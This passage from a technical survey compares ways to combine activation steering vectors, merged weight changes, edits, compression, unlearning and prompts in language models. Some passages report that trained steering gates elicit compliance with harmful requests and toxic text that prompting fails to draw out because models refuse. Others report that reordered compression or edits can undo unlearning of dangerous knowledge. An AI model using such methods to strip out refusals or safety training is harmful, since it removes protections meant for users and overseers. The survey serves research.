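ORBIT did much better on character traits, but its coherence score was 3 to 5 points out of 100 lower than the unsteered model's. On tones, its average was about the same as plain addition's, though the improvement was more even across the three. Ghasemi and colleagues think it does better on traits because rotation is gentle enough to apply at every layer, while repeated addition soon damages the text. Their comparison doesn't separate the effect of rotating from the effect of steering at more layers.

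### Learning when each vector should act

Two vectors can't interfere at a token where only one of them is active. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, built a method called MAT-Steer around this idea. It gives each attribute $t$ a vector $\theta_t$ and a gate with a value between 0 and 1:

$$h' = h + \sum_t G_t(h)\,\theta_t, \qquad G_t(h) = \sigma(w_t \cdot h + b_t).$$

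The function $\sigma$ squeezes any number into that range. MAT-Steer then rescales the result to the activation's original length.

Training adjusts the vectors and gates together, using a loss with four terms. The first makes the steered activations from bad answers resemble the activations from good answers. The second keeps the gates near zero on good answers, which need no correction. The third, a sparsity term, penalises open gates on bad answers so that only the relevant ones open. The fourth penalises the squared cosine between each pair of vectors, which pushes them towards right angles without requiring them to be orthogonal.

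Nguyen and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B towards truthfulness and away from toxicity and bias at the same time, then measured its accuracy on a multiple-choice test of each trait. The table includes LITO, the best of the earlier activation methods they tried.

| Method | Truthfulness | Toxicity | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 49.9 | 48.1 | 51.8 |
| Examples in the prompt | 55.3 | 51.3 | 56.5 |
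| LoRA on sample answers | 54.0 | 55.5 | 57.3 |
| LITO | 58.6 | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| MAT-Steer | 61.9 | 57.6 | 60.3 |

The gates seem to matter more than keeping the vectors orthogonal. Accuracy on truthfulness fell by 2.3 points without the orthogonality term, 3.9 without the sparsity term, and 4.6 without the term that keeps gates closed on good answers. On toxic sentences, the toxicity gate averaged 0.61 and the other gates 0.14. On neutral sentences, all the gates stayed near 0.1.

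However, MAT-Steer is hard to reproduce. *Contextual Gates* found that MAT-Steer's second attribute often had little effect, and the paper on the coordinate method reports being unable to fully recreate MAT-Steer's data or adapt its code. Adding an attribute also requires retraining the vectors and gates.

#### Gates for vectors that already exist

Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, left the steering vector fixed and trained only the gate. Their method, CLAS, works at every layer and computes

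$$h' = h + (w \cdot h + b)\,d,$$

where $d$ is the ready-made vector and training sets $w$ and $b$. Unlike MAT-Steer's gate, this one can take any value, including negative ones. About ten sample answers per task were enough to train it.

CLAS used the same vectors as constant-strength steering and raised average accuracy over 11 tasks from 73.8% to 83.6% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 65.1% to 86.5% on Qwen2.5 7B. Training the gates took about three minutes on these models, while searching for the best constant strength took about an hour. The gates helped most with step-by-step mathematics (34 points) and translation (22 points), and made little difference to positive sentiment (1.5 points). They could also push sentiment in opposite directions in two fields of the same answer, which a constant strength can't do.

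Hsu and colleagues found that gates could often steer with a random direction. On Qwen, a gated random direction reached 72.4%, higher than a proper steering vector at constant strength. On Llama 3.1 8B, it reached 63.1%, lower than the constant-strength vector. This is less surprising if CLAS is a form of rank-one LoRA in which training sets $A$ but not $B$. Much of the control comes from the trained gate, so CLAS is closer to light fine-tuning than the phrase "ready-made vector" suggests.

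### Training the gates together

Gates trained separately run into trouble when an operator combines them. The other attribute's vector has already changed the activations at earlier layers, so each gate receives inputs unlike its training data. *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates* deals with this through a method called Joint-CLAS:

1. For each attribute and layer, the researchers compute a difference-in-means vector from 900 examples with the attribute and 900 without it, and rescale it to length 1.
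2. They train a gate for each attribute alone, on 60 sample answers. A penalty keeps the gate's output near the constant strength that works best for the model, because otherwise the gate may hardly act at all.
3. They switch on both attributes at every layer and add their gated vectors together. Both gates compute their strengths from the same activation.
4. Starting from the separate gates, they train both together to make the sample answers more probable. The vectors and the model's weights stay fixed.

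A sequential version keeps the first gate fixed and trains only the second, with both active. The separate training in step 2 helps. Starting joint training from random gates instead lowered the score on Llama 3.1 8B from 83.2 to 72.1.

The experiments covered nine models with 2 to 14 billion weights and 126 pairs, each combining one of nine output languages with one of 14 behaviours. The questions were in several languages, so answering in English was also a real requirement. Scores are out of 100 and, for most behaviours, combine success on both the language and the behaviour with relevance to the question.

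| Method | All languages | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint gates | 82.5 | 82.5 | 79.7 |
| Sequential gates | 78.3 | 81.8 | 74.2 |
| Prompting | 72.4 | 73.3 | 69.2 |
| Separately trained gates | 64.8 | 71.2 | 57.7 |
| Constant strength | 49.6 | 70.6 | 26.5 |
| ORBIT | 48.2 | 77.9 | 22.4 |
| K-Steering | 43.2 | 50.8 | 33.7 |

Gates trained jointly scored almost 18 points higher than gates trained separately, and at least 77.1 on every model. Joint gates also worked for three attributes, scoring at least 80 on every model.

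Plain addition can probably do better than the constant-strength figure suggests, because the researchers added both vectors at every layer, whereas Kang and colleagues had chosen one suitable layer for each. The K-Steering result also warrants caution, because this version used a linear classifier. A linear classifier's scores have the same gradient at every activation, so the steering direction doesn't adapt to the activation, which is what normally distinguishes K-Steering from adding a fixed vector.

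#### The lead over prompting

Models refuse to show some behaviours when asked, which lowers prompting's average score. Two of the 14 behaviours were complying with harmful requests and writing toxic text. When each was the only target, prompting scored just 8.4 on the first and 15.4 on the second, compared with an average of 80.3 over all languages and behaviours. Joint-CLAS learned these two behaviours from answers by a model without safety training.

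Joint gates do not always outperform prompting on harmless combinations. With Aya Expanse 8B, one of the nine models, prompting scored 82.2 and joint gates 78.7 when the target combined a language, humour and unbiased answers. When compliance with harmful requests replaced unbiased answers, prompting fell to 58.9 and joint gates scored 83.0.

Prompting also did better on questions in seven languages absent from the gates' training. Averaged over language-style pairs, it scored 79, compared with 68 for joint gates and 45 for constant strength. On this evidence, an operator who wants harmless behaviours and expects unfamiliar kinds of input has little reason to prefer joint gates to prompting.

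#### General knowledge

Gates damaged general knowledge much less than constant strengths. On four multiple-choice tests, average accuracy was 70.7% without steering, 63.9% with jointly trained gates for a pair of attributes, and 41.6% with constant strengths. These averages cover only two Llama models and four attribute pairs. Separately trained gates scored about 62.1%, so joint training accounts for little of the benefit.

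#### How the gates change

On Llama 3.1 8B, joint training made the two vectors act together more strongly, with the average product of their gates' strengths rising from 0.08 to 0.46. The strengths had the same sign at 39% of positions, down from 71%. The cosine between the vectors was low throughout. Successful combination seems to depend on coordinating the strengths, which an operator can't do by looking at the angle between the vectors.

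### What joint training costs

The methods differ most in what an operator has to redo when the requirements change.

| Method | Work for each attribute | Work for each combination |
|---|---|---|
| Setting coordinates | collect contrasting examples, calibrate strengths | recompute a small matrix |
| ORBIT | collect contrasting examples | rebuild the subspace, tune one optional strength |
| K-Steering | collect labelled examples, retrain the shared classifier | tune one strength |
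| MAT-Steer | collect good and bad answers | train all vectors and gates |
| Separately trained gates | collect contrasting examples and sample answers, train one gate | none |
| Joint gates | the same as for separate gates | train the gates together |

A joint training run took 273.5 seconds on average on one data-centre graphics processor, so training all 126 pairs would take nearly ten hours per model, not counting any search for good training settings. Joint training is manageable for a company that always needs the same few combinations, but awkward for a service that lets each user pick from dozens of traits, because the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of traits.

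Joint training also needs sample answers, ideally ones that show every attribute in the combination. The researchers say their training answers did this, but they also report reusing answers collected for the behaviour alone, so it is unclear how much new data each combination requires. If an operator has to collect answers for every combination, ready-made vectors lose much of their appeal.

Fine-tuning is an obvious alternative once someone is training for each combination of steering vectors. With ten sample answers per task, Hsu and colleagues found that CLAS and a rank-one LoRA scored about the same on Llama 3.1 8B (83.5% and 82.9%), while CLAS did better on Qwen and LoRA did better on a 1B Llama model. Those tests covered one task at a time. The comparison of joint gates didn't include a LoRA trained on the same answers, so it doesn't show whether keeping the steering vectors fixed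 still helps when training for each combination.

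## Can separate changes to the weights be combined?

Separately trained changes to the weights can often be added together if they all start from the same base model, but each usually loses some of its effect. When researchers merged the changes for five personality traits, they could set each trait's level much less reliably than when they changed a single trait, and less reliably than with a prompt. When changes are made one after another, the order can affect whether the first one persists. Most of this evidence is about knowledge and task skills, and much less is about traits or style.

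### Adding and subtracting fine-tunes

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, subtracted a model's original weights $\theta_0$ from its weights $\theta_t$ after fine-tuning on a task $t$. They called the difference a task vector, $\tau_t = \theta_t - \theta_0$, and added scaled task vectors back to the original model:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_0 + \lambda \sum_t \tau_t.$$

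With one task vector and $\lambda = 1$, this gives back the fine-tuned model. A negative $\lambda$ moves the model away from the task. The example below adds the task vectors from two made-up fine-tunes of a four-weight model, with $\lambda = 1$.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Change from fine-tune A | +0.4 | 0 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
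| Change from fine-tune B | +0.3 | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Sum of the changes | +0.7 | +0.2 | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| Merged model | 1.7 | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

At weight 1 the changes add up, so the merged weight moves further than it did in either fine-tune. At weight 3 they mostly cancel, leaving only a third of A's change, in the opposite direction to B's.

Ilharco and colleagues tested subtraction by fine-tuning GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and subtracting the resulting task vector from the original model. Toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, compared with 1.8% after ordinary fine-tuning on non-toxic comments. They tested addition mainly on image classifiers. Models with two task vectors kept 98.9% of the specialist models' accuracy on average, and the best model with all eight task vectors kept 91.2%. The task vectors were nearly orthogonal, which the researchers suspected was why they interfered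 so little with each other.

Later work on image generators gives some reason to doubt that explanation. *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (2025) reports that forcing LoRA changes, or adapters, to act in orthogonal directions did not improve the merged result. On one measure of image quality, the orthogonal version scored 59.7 and direct merging 62.8. The same paper points out that adding two weight changes has the same effect on a layer's output as adding their separate outputs:

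$$(\Delta W_1 + \Delta W_2)\,h = \Delta W_1 h + \Delta W_2 h.$$

Merged adapters can therefore interfere in the same way as steering vectors, through overlapping pushes at one layer and non-linear steps in later ones.

Adapters also allow a mistake that steering vectors do not. A LoRA file stores the two factors $B$ and $A$, and adding the factors separately gives

$$(B_1 + B_2)(A_1 + A_2) = B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1.$$

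The last two terms appear in neither adapter. At rank one, $A$ determines how strongly the push $B$ acts on each token, so each of these terms applies one adapter's push where the other's should act. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) shows that averaging the factors causes the same problem, and merges the products $BA$ instead.

### Methods for reducing the conflict

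TIES, a standard merging method, removes conflicts between fine-tunes one weight at a time. It keeps only the largest changes from each fine-tune, chooses a sign for each weight, and discards changes with the opposite sign. In the example above, it would keep A's +0.3 at weight 3 and drop B's −0.2.

DARE, which stands for "drop and rescale", discards changes at random. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, set each change $\delta$ to zero with probability $p$ and divided the remaining ones by $1-p$. The average change stays the same:

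$$p \times 0 + (1-p) \times \frac{\delta}{1-p} = \delta.$$

With $p = 0.5$, A's changes might become (0.8, 0, 0, −0.2) and B's (0, 0.4, −0.4, 0), so A and B no longer change any of the same weights. Yu and colleagues found that they could often drop 90% of the changes, and sometimes 99%, with little loss of ability. This worked for ordinary fine-tuning, which usually changed weights by no more than 0.002, but not for further pretraining, which changed them by up to about 0.03.

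The derivation explains why DARE does little damage to a single fine-tune. It gives weaker support to the claim that DARE reduces conflict between fine-tunes, because on average the merged change is still the plain sum of the separate changes. If A and B push a layer's output in opposite directions, they still do so on average after DARE.

Recent tests of these methods have produced conflicting results. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) merged four adapters into Llama 3.1 8B. Naive sequential merging cut accuracy on school mathematics from 70.7% to 60.3% and on programming from 62.8% to 44.5%. TIES and half-strength task arithmetic kept mathematics accuracy close to the unmerged model's and preserved programming best, while DARE lost a substantial amount on both. Some of task arithmetic's advantage may come from the lower strength. When one of the four adapters was defective, the naive merge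 lost 21.7 points in mathematics instead of 10.5, so an operator should test each adapter alone before attributing the loss to interference.

*Souper-Model* (2025) also reports that TIES and DARE caused severe losses in areas such as tool use, and that simply averaging well-chosen models was more stable. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, merged up to 12 public fine-tunes of each of four models. Of the six methods they tested, only task arithmetic reliably improved on the base model, and it usually raised the average score over 16 benchmarks by less than 1%. TIES stayed close to the base model, but they had set its overall strength to 0.1, against 1 for task arithmetic, so it could not have helped or harmed much.

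How developers train the adapters may matter more than how they merge them. *Come Together, But Not Right Now* (2025) introduces a training strategy called CoTo. On Llama 2 7B, adapters trained with CoTo reached 58.5% average accuracy after a simple merge, compared with 47.2% for ordinary adapters. CoTo helps only people who can retrain their adapters.

### Merging traits and styles

Sun, Baek and Kim ran one of the few detailed tests on traits in *Personality Vector* (2025). They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B separately for high and low levels of five personality traits, such as extraversion and agreeableness, then subtracted the original weights from each fine-tuned model's weights to get a vector. When they applied a single vector, its strength had a correlation above 0.9 with the model's score on a personality questionnaire. Agreeableness scores could range from 1.1 to 4.9 on a five-point scale.

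They then merged five vectors at a time, one for each trait, in all 32 combinations of high and low. The table gives the average correlation between a trait's intended level and each of two measures of it, the questionnaire and the style of a short self-description. The prompts set the level with words such as "very" and "a bit".

| Method | Questionnaire | Writing style |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.83 | 0.29 |
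| Task arithmetic | 0.58 | 0.18 |
| Task arithmetic with DARE | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| TIES | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| TIES with DARE | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| Changing individual neurons' activations | 0.43 | 0.21 |

DARE helped here, unlike in the tests on task skills, but prompting still gave much better control on the questionnaire. Interference probably explains only part of the fall from 0.9 to 0.58, because the merged vectors were also used at lower strengths. Single vectors had strengths of up to 2, while the merged ones had strengths of only 0.1 to 0.4, because the model followed instructions less well when the five strengths added up to more than 2. Lower strengths produce smaller differences, which are harder to detect.

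Subtracting the vectors was less successful. Subtracting a high-trait vector lowered the trait's score, as intended. Subtracting a low-trait vector should have raised it, and the paper's text says it did, but its figures show all five scores falling. Agreeableness, for example, fell from 4.24 to 3.60. The model also began to answer with disclaimers about being an AI without feelings. Sun and colleagues explain that every vector contains some general conversational ability as well as its trait, so subtracting the vector removes both.

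#### Contrastive weight steering

Subtracting one fine-tune from another can remove what they share. Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, train one small fine-tune to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite. If the changes are $\Delta_+$ and $\Delta_-$, the direction is

$$(\theta_0 + \Delta_+) - (\theta_0 + \Delta_-) = \Delta_+ - \Delta_-.$$

This is the same idea as DiffMean, applied to weights instead of activations. For example, the effects of a conversational format common to both training sets should largely cancel.

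Fierro and Roger used such directions to reduce sycophancy and, as a test, to induce harmful behaviour. Weight steering often generalised better than activation steering to situations unlike the training data, and gave stronger control before general abilities deteriorated. It could also remove some of the sycophancy that fine-tuning on another task had introduced, while keeping the gains on that task. These results favour changing the weights when a behaviour has to hold in unfamiliar situations, but they cover one behaviour at a time, not several combined. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, likewise subtract the weights of models trained on contrasting writing styles and add the difference to a base model at an adjustable strength.

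#### Correcting the interaction

Kunda and colleagues, whose adapters for three styles controlled behaviour better than the activation vectors made from them, also trained a correction for combinations. For two adapters with strengths $s_1$ and $s_2$, their method, HeRD-Merging, uses

$$\Delta W = s_1\,\Delta W_1 + s_2\,\Delta W_2 + \eta\,s_1 s_2\,R.$$

The extra matrix $R$ acts only when both strengths are above zero, so each adapter works as before when used alone. Training adjusts $R$ until the merged model's predictions combine the two separate effects. If one adapter doubles a token's probability and the other triples it, the target is six times the original probability, before all the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. The number $\eta$ limits the correction's size. HeRD-Merging combined behaviours only as well as ordinary merging methods did, but its merged changes converted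 more accurately into steering vectors.

Merging adapters can also cause unintended behaviour. *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026) found that it could make a model's reasoning text leak into its answers, and attributed this to conflicts in the last layers. The next section covers trained steering tokens, an alternative to merged adapters.

### Why the order of changes matters

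Adding ready-made task vectors gives the same weights in any order. Most other changes to a model do not work this way, because a method such as fine-tuning or compression calculates its change from the weights it receives. Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, tested 417 combinations of three kinds of change, mainly on Llama 3 8B:

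- Knowledge editing changes the model's answers to chosen factual questions, here 50 at a time. The methods were fine-tuning, LoRA and MEMIT, which alters weights associated with particular facts.
- Compression makes the model smaller. Wanda and SparseGPT set a share of the weights to zero (pruning), while GPTQ and AWQ store each weight with fewer bits (quantisation).
- Unlearning removes unwanted knowledge, here about biological and cyber threats.

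They applied each pair in both orders and compared the scores. If a measure such as edit success is $a$ in one order and $b$ in the other, then

$$\text{order-free error} = 1 - \max(a, b), \qquad \text{order sensitivity} = |a - b|.$$

The first gives the loss that remains even in the better order. The second gives the cost of choosing the wrong one. Both can also be accumulated over a range of compression levels. (The paper's printed formula for order-free error has the minimum, but its description and results use the maximum.)

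The table shows edit success, where 1 is perfect. Without compression, the three editing methods scored 0.99, 1.00 and 0.89.

| Editing method | Compression | Edit first | Compress first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Wanda, 55% of weights removed | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| Fine-tuning | GPTQ, 4 bits | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Fine-tuning | AWQ, 4 bits | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| LoRA | Wanda, 55% of weights removed | 0.18 | 0.68 |
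| LoRA | GPTQ, 4 bits | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| LoRA | AWQ, 4 bits | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| MEMIT | Wanda, 55% of weights removed | 0.32 | 0.37 |
| MEMIT | GPTQ, 4 bits | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| MEMIT | AWQ, 4 bits | 0.93 | 0.92 |

For fine-tuning with GPTQ, the order-free error is 0.21 and the order sensitivity is 0.35. The opposite order worked better for pruning, with the edit made after the model was pruned, probably because the edit can then adapt to the weights that remain, while pruning an edited model can damage weights the edit relies on.

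Rounding may explain the loss with GPTQ. Suppose quantisation rounds every weight to the nearest 0.1, and an edit adds 0.02 to a weight of 0.34. Editing first gives 0.36, which rounds to 0.4. Compressing first gives 0.3, the edit raises it to 0.32, and compressing again returns it to 0.3, so the edit disappears. As in this example, Kolbeinsson and colleagues generally had to compress the model again after editing. But AWQ also rounds weights and shows no such loss, so rounding can't be the whole explanation.

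#### Compression and the other two changes

Stronger compression degraded edits faster than it degraded general knowledge, so an operator who tested only general knowledge would miss most of the damage. In a model edited by fine-tuning, removing 45% of the weights with SparseGPT cut edit success from 0.99 to 0.64, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell only from 61% to 53%.

Compressing the model first also made unlearning harder. Llama 3 8B answered 58% of the questions about dangerous knowledge correctly, where guessing gives 25%. RMU, which disrupts activations on the unwanted topic, reduced this to 29%. When GPTQ compressed the model to 4 bits before RMU was applied, accuracy fell only to 45%. Applying RMU before GPTQ reduced it to 27%. AWQ was again an exception, as unlearning worked well in either order.

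#### Editing and unlearning

RMU combined well with all three editing methods in either order. RMU and MEMIT combined well even when they changed the same layers, so they did not need separate layers to avoid interference.

Gradient difference, an unlearning method that trains the model away from the unwanted answers while preserving its other predictions, was much more sensitive to order. Edit success was 0.32 when unlearning followed fine-tuning edits and 0.99 when it came first. With LoRA edits, both orders failed. Unlearning second cut edit success to 0.44, while editing second brought accuracy on the dangerous questions back to 54%, almost undoing the unlearning. Kolbeinsson and colleagues conclude that editing generally leaves unlearning intact, but the combination of LoRA and gradient difference is a clear exception.

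#### How far the order can be planned

No single order suits every model and method. When Wanda removed 25% of the weights, MEMIT's edit success differed by 0.24 between orders on Llama 3 8B, but by at most 0.01 on Mistral 7B and Yi 1.5 9B. Kolbeinsson and colleagues advise unlearning before compression when combining just those two. For all three changes, they recommend compressing, then unlearning, then editing, but their results give mixed support for this. On the instruction-tuned Llama, that order gave 87% edit success and 31% accuracy on the dangerous questions, where lower is better. Editing, then compressing, then unlearning gave 95% edit success and 27% accuracy on those questions, but its MMLU accuracy was three points lower.

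These experiments show that a later change can weaken an earlier one without much effect on general test scores. They measured only knowledge, so they don't show how often a later change weakens a friendly tone or a habit of refusing. A style spread across many weights might or might not survive compression better than a single fact.

*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) looks at behaviour more directly, in experiments that wrote a steering direction into the weights and then fine-tuned the model. The steered behaviour sometimes faded substantially, but fine-tuning had reversed only 0.4% of the weight edit on average, and never more than 2%. Fine-tuning changed the weights more along the steering direction than along random ones, but about 93% of that change pointed away from the direction that would have undone the edit. The edit can therefore remain in the weights after its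 effect has gone, so an operator has to test the behaviour again after each later change. Another option is to train the changes together, as Adila and colleagues did with weights and activations in work covered later.

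## What happens when prompts are combined with steering?

Combining a prompt with a second control usually produces a behaviour more reliably than using either alone. When examples in a prompt and a steering vector push towards the same yes-or-no answer, their effects add up on a logarithmic scale, so each can partly replace the other. Using both is more worthwhile when they supply different things, as when a prompt sets a limit of three sentences and a vector pushes towards brevity in general. For combinations of checkable requirements, such as a language and a word count, written instructions used with trained tokens have given the best results. On one model, this raised accuracy by nearly 13 percentage points over instructions alone.

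### Examples as evidence, steering as a shift in the prior

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat both controls as ways of changing how probable a concept is to the model. The concept $c$ might be a persona with an interest in science, and $c'$ stands for everything else. For a prompt $x$, Bayes' rule gives

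$$\log\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log\frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')}.$$

The left side is the log-odds of the persona. The prior compares $p(c)$ with $p(c')$, the probabilities of the persona and the alternative before the model reads the prompt. The last term, the evidence, measures how much better the persona accounts for the prompt than the alternative. Each question answered in character in the prompt adds evidence for the persona.

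A steering vector shifts the prior instead, because it gives the same push whatever the text. Suppose the model computes the log-odds as $d \cdot h$ plus a constant, where $h$ is the activation and $d$ is the concept's direction. Adding $m\,d$ to the activation gives

$$d \cdot (h + m\,d) = d \cdot h + m\,\lVert d\rVert^2.$$

With $d$ = (2, 0) and a strength of 0.5, the log-odds rise by 0.5 × 4 = 2 for every $h$. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives a similar result for a simplified language model, in which steering multiplies each token's probability by an exponential factor. This is the same as adding to the logarithm of the probability.

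Examples count for less as their number $N$ grows, so Bigelow and colleagues use a power of $N$ below one. Their full formula is

$$\text{log-odds} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

Here $b$ is the log-odds with neither control, $a$ is the value of one unit of steering strength, and $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ set how fast the evidence accumulates.

### Why a small change can flip the behaviour

Suppose a persona's log-odds are $-4 + 0.5\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of examples in the prompt. The persona's answer becomes as likely as the alternative when the log-odds reach zero, which happens at $\sqrt{N} = 8$, or 64 examples. If a steering vector adds 2 to the log-odds, the formula becomes $-2 + 0.5\sqrt{N}$, which reaches zero at 16 examples, 48 fewer than without steering.

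| Examples | Log-odds, no steering | Probability | Log-odds, with steering | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 2% | −2 | 12% |
| 16 | −2 | 12% | 0 | 50% |
| 36 | −1 | 27% | 1 | 73% |
| 64 | 0 | 50% | 2 | 88% |
| 144 | 2 | 88% | 4 | 98% |

The same steering push raises the probability by 10 percentage points with no examples in the prompt, 46 with 36 examples and 10 with 144. The effect varies because log-odds turn into probabilities through an S-shaped curve that is steepest at zero log-odds and nearly flat at both ends. An operator can therefore increase either the number of examples or the steering strength considerably with little effect, then get a large effect from a small further increase. The change is even more abrupt if the model always gives its most probable answer. In this example, the unsteered model would then answer out of character with 60 examples and in character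 with 68.

The curve can also make two controls look more complementary than they are. Sixteen examples alone raise the probability from 2% to 12%, and so does the vector alone, but together they raise it to 50%. Someone who compared only the percentages would see a strong interaction, although the two effects add in log-odds. With 144 examples in the prompt, the same person might conclude that the vector does almost nothing.

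### How well the formula predicts behaviour

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five sets of 1,000 questions. Each question asked whether the model would make a particular statement, and the model had to answer Yes or No. Three sets covered callous or manipulative personalities, and the other two covered moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The prompts contained up to 128 earlier questions answered in character.

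They ran Llama 3.1 8B with 25 different numbers of examples and 29 steering strengths, averaged its probabilities over 100 random prompts for each setting, and fitted the formula's four numbers to each persona. To check the fit, they left out about three neighbouring strengths at a time and predicted the results for them. The predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. They also predicted the crossover point, the number of examples at which the persona's answer becomes the more likely one:

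$$N^* = \left[-\frac{a\,m + b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)}.$$

The correlation between predicted and actual crossover points was 0.97. It was also 0.97 on Gemma 2 9B, and 0.91 on Qwen2.5 7B. The overall fit was just as good on Llama 3.1 70B, which needed only a few examples to adopt a persona.

The crossover result is more convincing. Once a model has adopted a persona, its probabilities stay close to 1, and any S-shaped formula would fit that part well. Most of the steering strengths left out of the fit also lay between strengths used in it, so the test mainly measured interpolation. For harmless traits that the models already tended to show, such as an interest in science or music, the correlation was 0.87.

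The additive rule also holds only over a limited range of steering strengths. On Llama 3.1 8B, that range was −3 to 3 for the three personality sets, but only −1.5 to 1.5 for the two nihilism sets. Outside these ranges, the model's answers moved towards 50/50, even with many examples in the prompt. This resembles the flattening of the preference curves in *Why Steering Works*. On one small model, Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect.

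More examples do not always help, either. Xu and colleagues tested prompts with up to 16 examples on their SteerEval benchmark. For broader behaviours, a few examples gave most of the gain. For exact wording, further examples usually helped less and sometimes lowered the score. A formula that only rises with $N$ cannot reproduce those drops. Xu and colleagues suggest that the model copies accidental features of the extra examples.

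Two simplifications matter when applying the formula to longer answers. First, the formula covers only the presence or absence of one concept, while real vectors can change several concepts at once. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering for sadness also changed how much anger a model judged a story to express. Second, a Yes-or-No test measures the model's probabilities at a single token, but *Steer Like the LLM* found that a prompt's effect varies from token to token.

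### What happens when the text disagrees

A model can give the same answer with a steering vector as with a prompt, but respond differently to later input. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this with coin tosses. They made a vector from the difference between records with 75% heads and records with 25% heads. They added it only at the last few positions of a record, then showed the model sixteen new tosses.

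In Llama 3.1 8B, at most 12% of the vector's effect remained after the new tosses, compared with 42% of the effect of a real record. In Qwen3 8B, the figures were 24% and 43%. A neutral passage of the same length about a library left the vector's effect in place, so the drop came from the new evidence rather than the extra text. In Qwen3.8 27B, by contrast, 40% of the vector's effect remained when the researchers added it at sixteen positions, more than the 29% for a real record. That model is newer and uses a different design in most of its layers, so the cause is unclear.

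A steering vector applied throughout the text acts as the constant offset in Bigelow and colleagues' formula, which new evidence does not remove. An operator who expects users to push back against a behaviour therefore has a reason to keep steering. Zhu and Zhu's prefix steering acts on only a few tokens and needs to be tested with contrary text before anyone relies on it.

Li and colleagues' results also suggest that the formula may not extend from examples to written instructions. In Llama 3.1 8B, a record of 64 tosses strongly affected the probability of heads as the next toss, while a stated probability had almost no effect. When they asked for the expected number of heads in 100 tosses, the reverse was true. Examples and statements with the same content can thus affect different kinds of answer.

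### Steering towards an instruction that is already in the prompt

Stolfo and colleagues computed a steering vector for each instruction, such as one to answer in JSON, by taking the difference between the model's mean activations on requests with and without the instruction. They then added each vector to the model's activations at one layer.

In tests of format instructions on four models with 2 to 9 billion weights, the models met about 10% of the requirements by accident when given neither an instruction nor steering. Steering alone raised this to about 30%, and the written instruction alone raised it to between 60% and 90%, depending on the model. In two of the four models, using both was noticeably better than using the instruction alone.

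The rule for setting the strength probably limited that gain. Instead of adding a fixed amount, Stolfo and colleagues moved each activation to a set position along the vector, like the method for warmth and sycophancy described earlier. The target was the average position when the instruction is present, so the vector does little where the prompt has worked and more where its effect has faded. They suggest that this could help in long answers, in which models tend to drift away from their instructions. (Another way to strengthen an instruction is to raise the model's attention to it, which a later section covers with the software toolkits.)

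In the length experiments, the prompt set a limit of one, two, three, four or five sentences, and a single vector, applied at a fixed strength, steered Phi-3 towards conciseness. Adding the vector improved compliance at all five limits. In an example without any length instruction, raising the steering strength from 0 to 40 shortened a film plot from 324 words to 23.

The vector made from the instruction "do not use this word" unexpectedly raised the probability of the forbidden word, presumably because the instruction has to mention it. Stolfo and colleagues instead made a vector for including the word and subtracted it. In one test, one of the two models they used for this task, Phi-3 or Gemma 2 2B, wrote "steps" in a guide despite an instruction not to use "step", and complied once they added steering.

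The researchers used separate requests to pick the layer to steer for each format instruction, and left the model unsteered if no layer helped. This left little risk of harm, but steering still usually lowered the quality of the answers slightly, about as much as adding a written instruction did, and a few answers turned into repetition or nonsense.

### Instructions compressed into tokens

Radevski and colleagues replaced each written instruction with a trained steering token, a single list of numbers that goes into the model after the user's request. They trained it by self-distillation, which means that the model learns from its own predictions:

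1. The model reads a request with a written instruction, such as "Answer in Spanish", and predicts each token of an answer.
2. The same model reads the request with the steering token in place of the instruction, and predicts the same answer.
3. Training adjusts the steering token to make the second set of predictions match the first. The model's weights stay fixed.

The researchers used ten wordings of every instruction, so that the token would not depend on one of them.

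They then trained an "and" token to join two behaviours. The model learns to predict the same answer from the request, one behaviour token, "and", and another behaviour token as it does from two written instructions. The behaviour tokens stay fixed at this stage, so "and" has to learn a way of joining them that works across pairs. A penalty on its squared cosine similarity with each behaviour token keeps it from becoming a copy of one of them.

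The 15 behaviours concern the language, word count, letter case and number of sentences, and a program can check all of them. Radevski and colleagues trained the "and" token on pairs drawn from 11 of the behaviours. They held back the other four (German, title case, 70–90 words and three sentences), so the training included no combination with any of these. It also included no combinations of three behaviours.

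The table gives the percentage of answers from Qwen3 8B that met every requirement. The order effect is the average gap, in points, between the best and worst order of the same behaviours. A language model rated the quality of the successful answers from 1 to 5.

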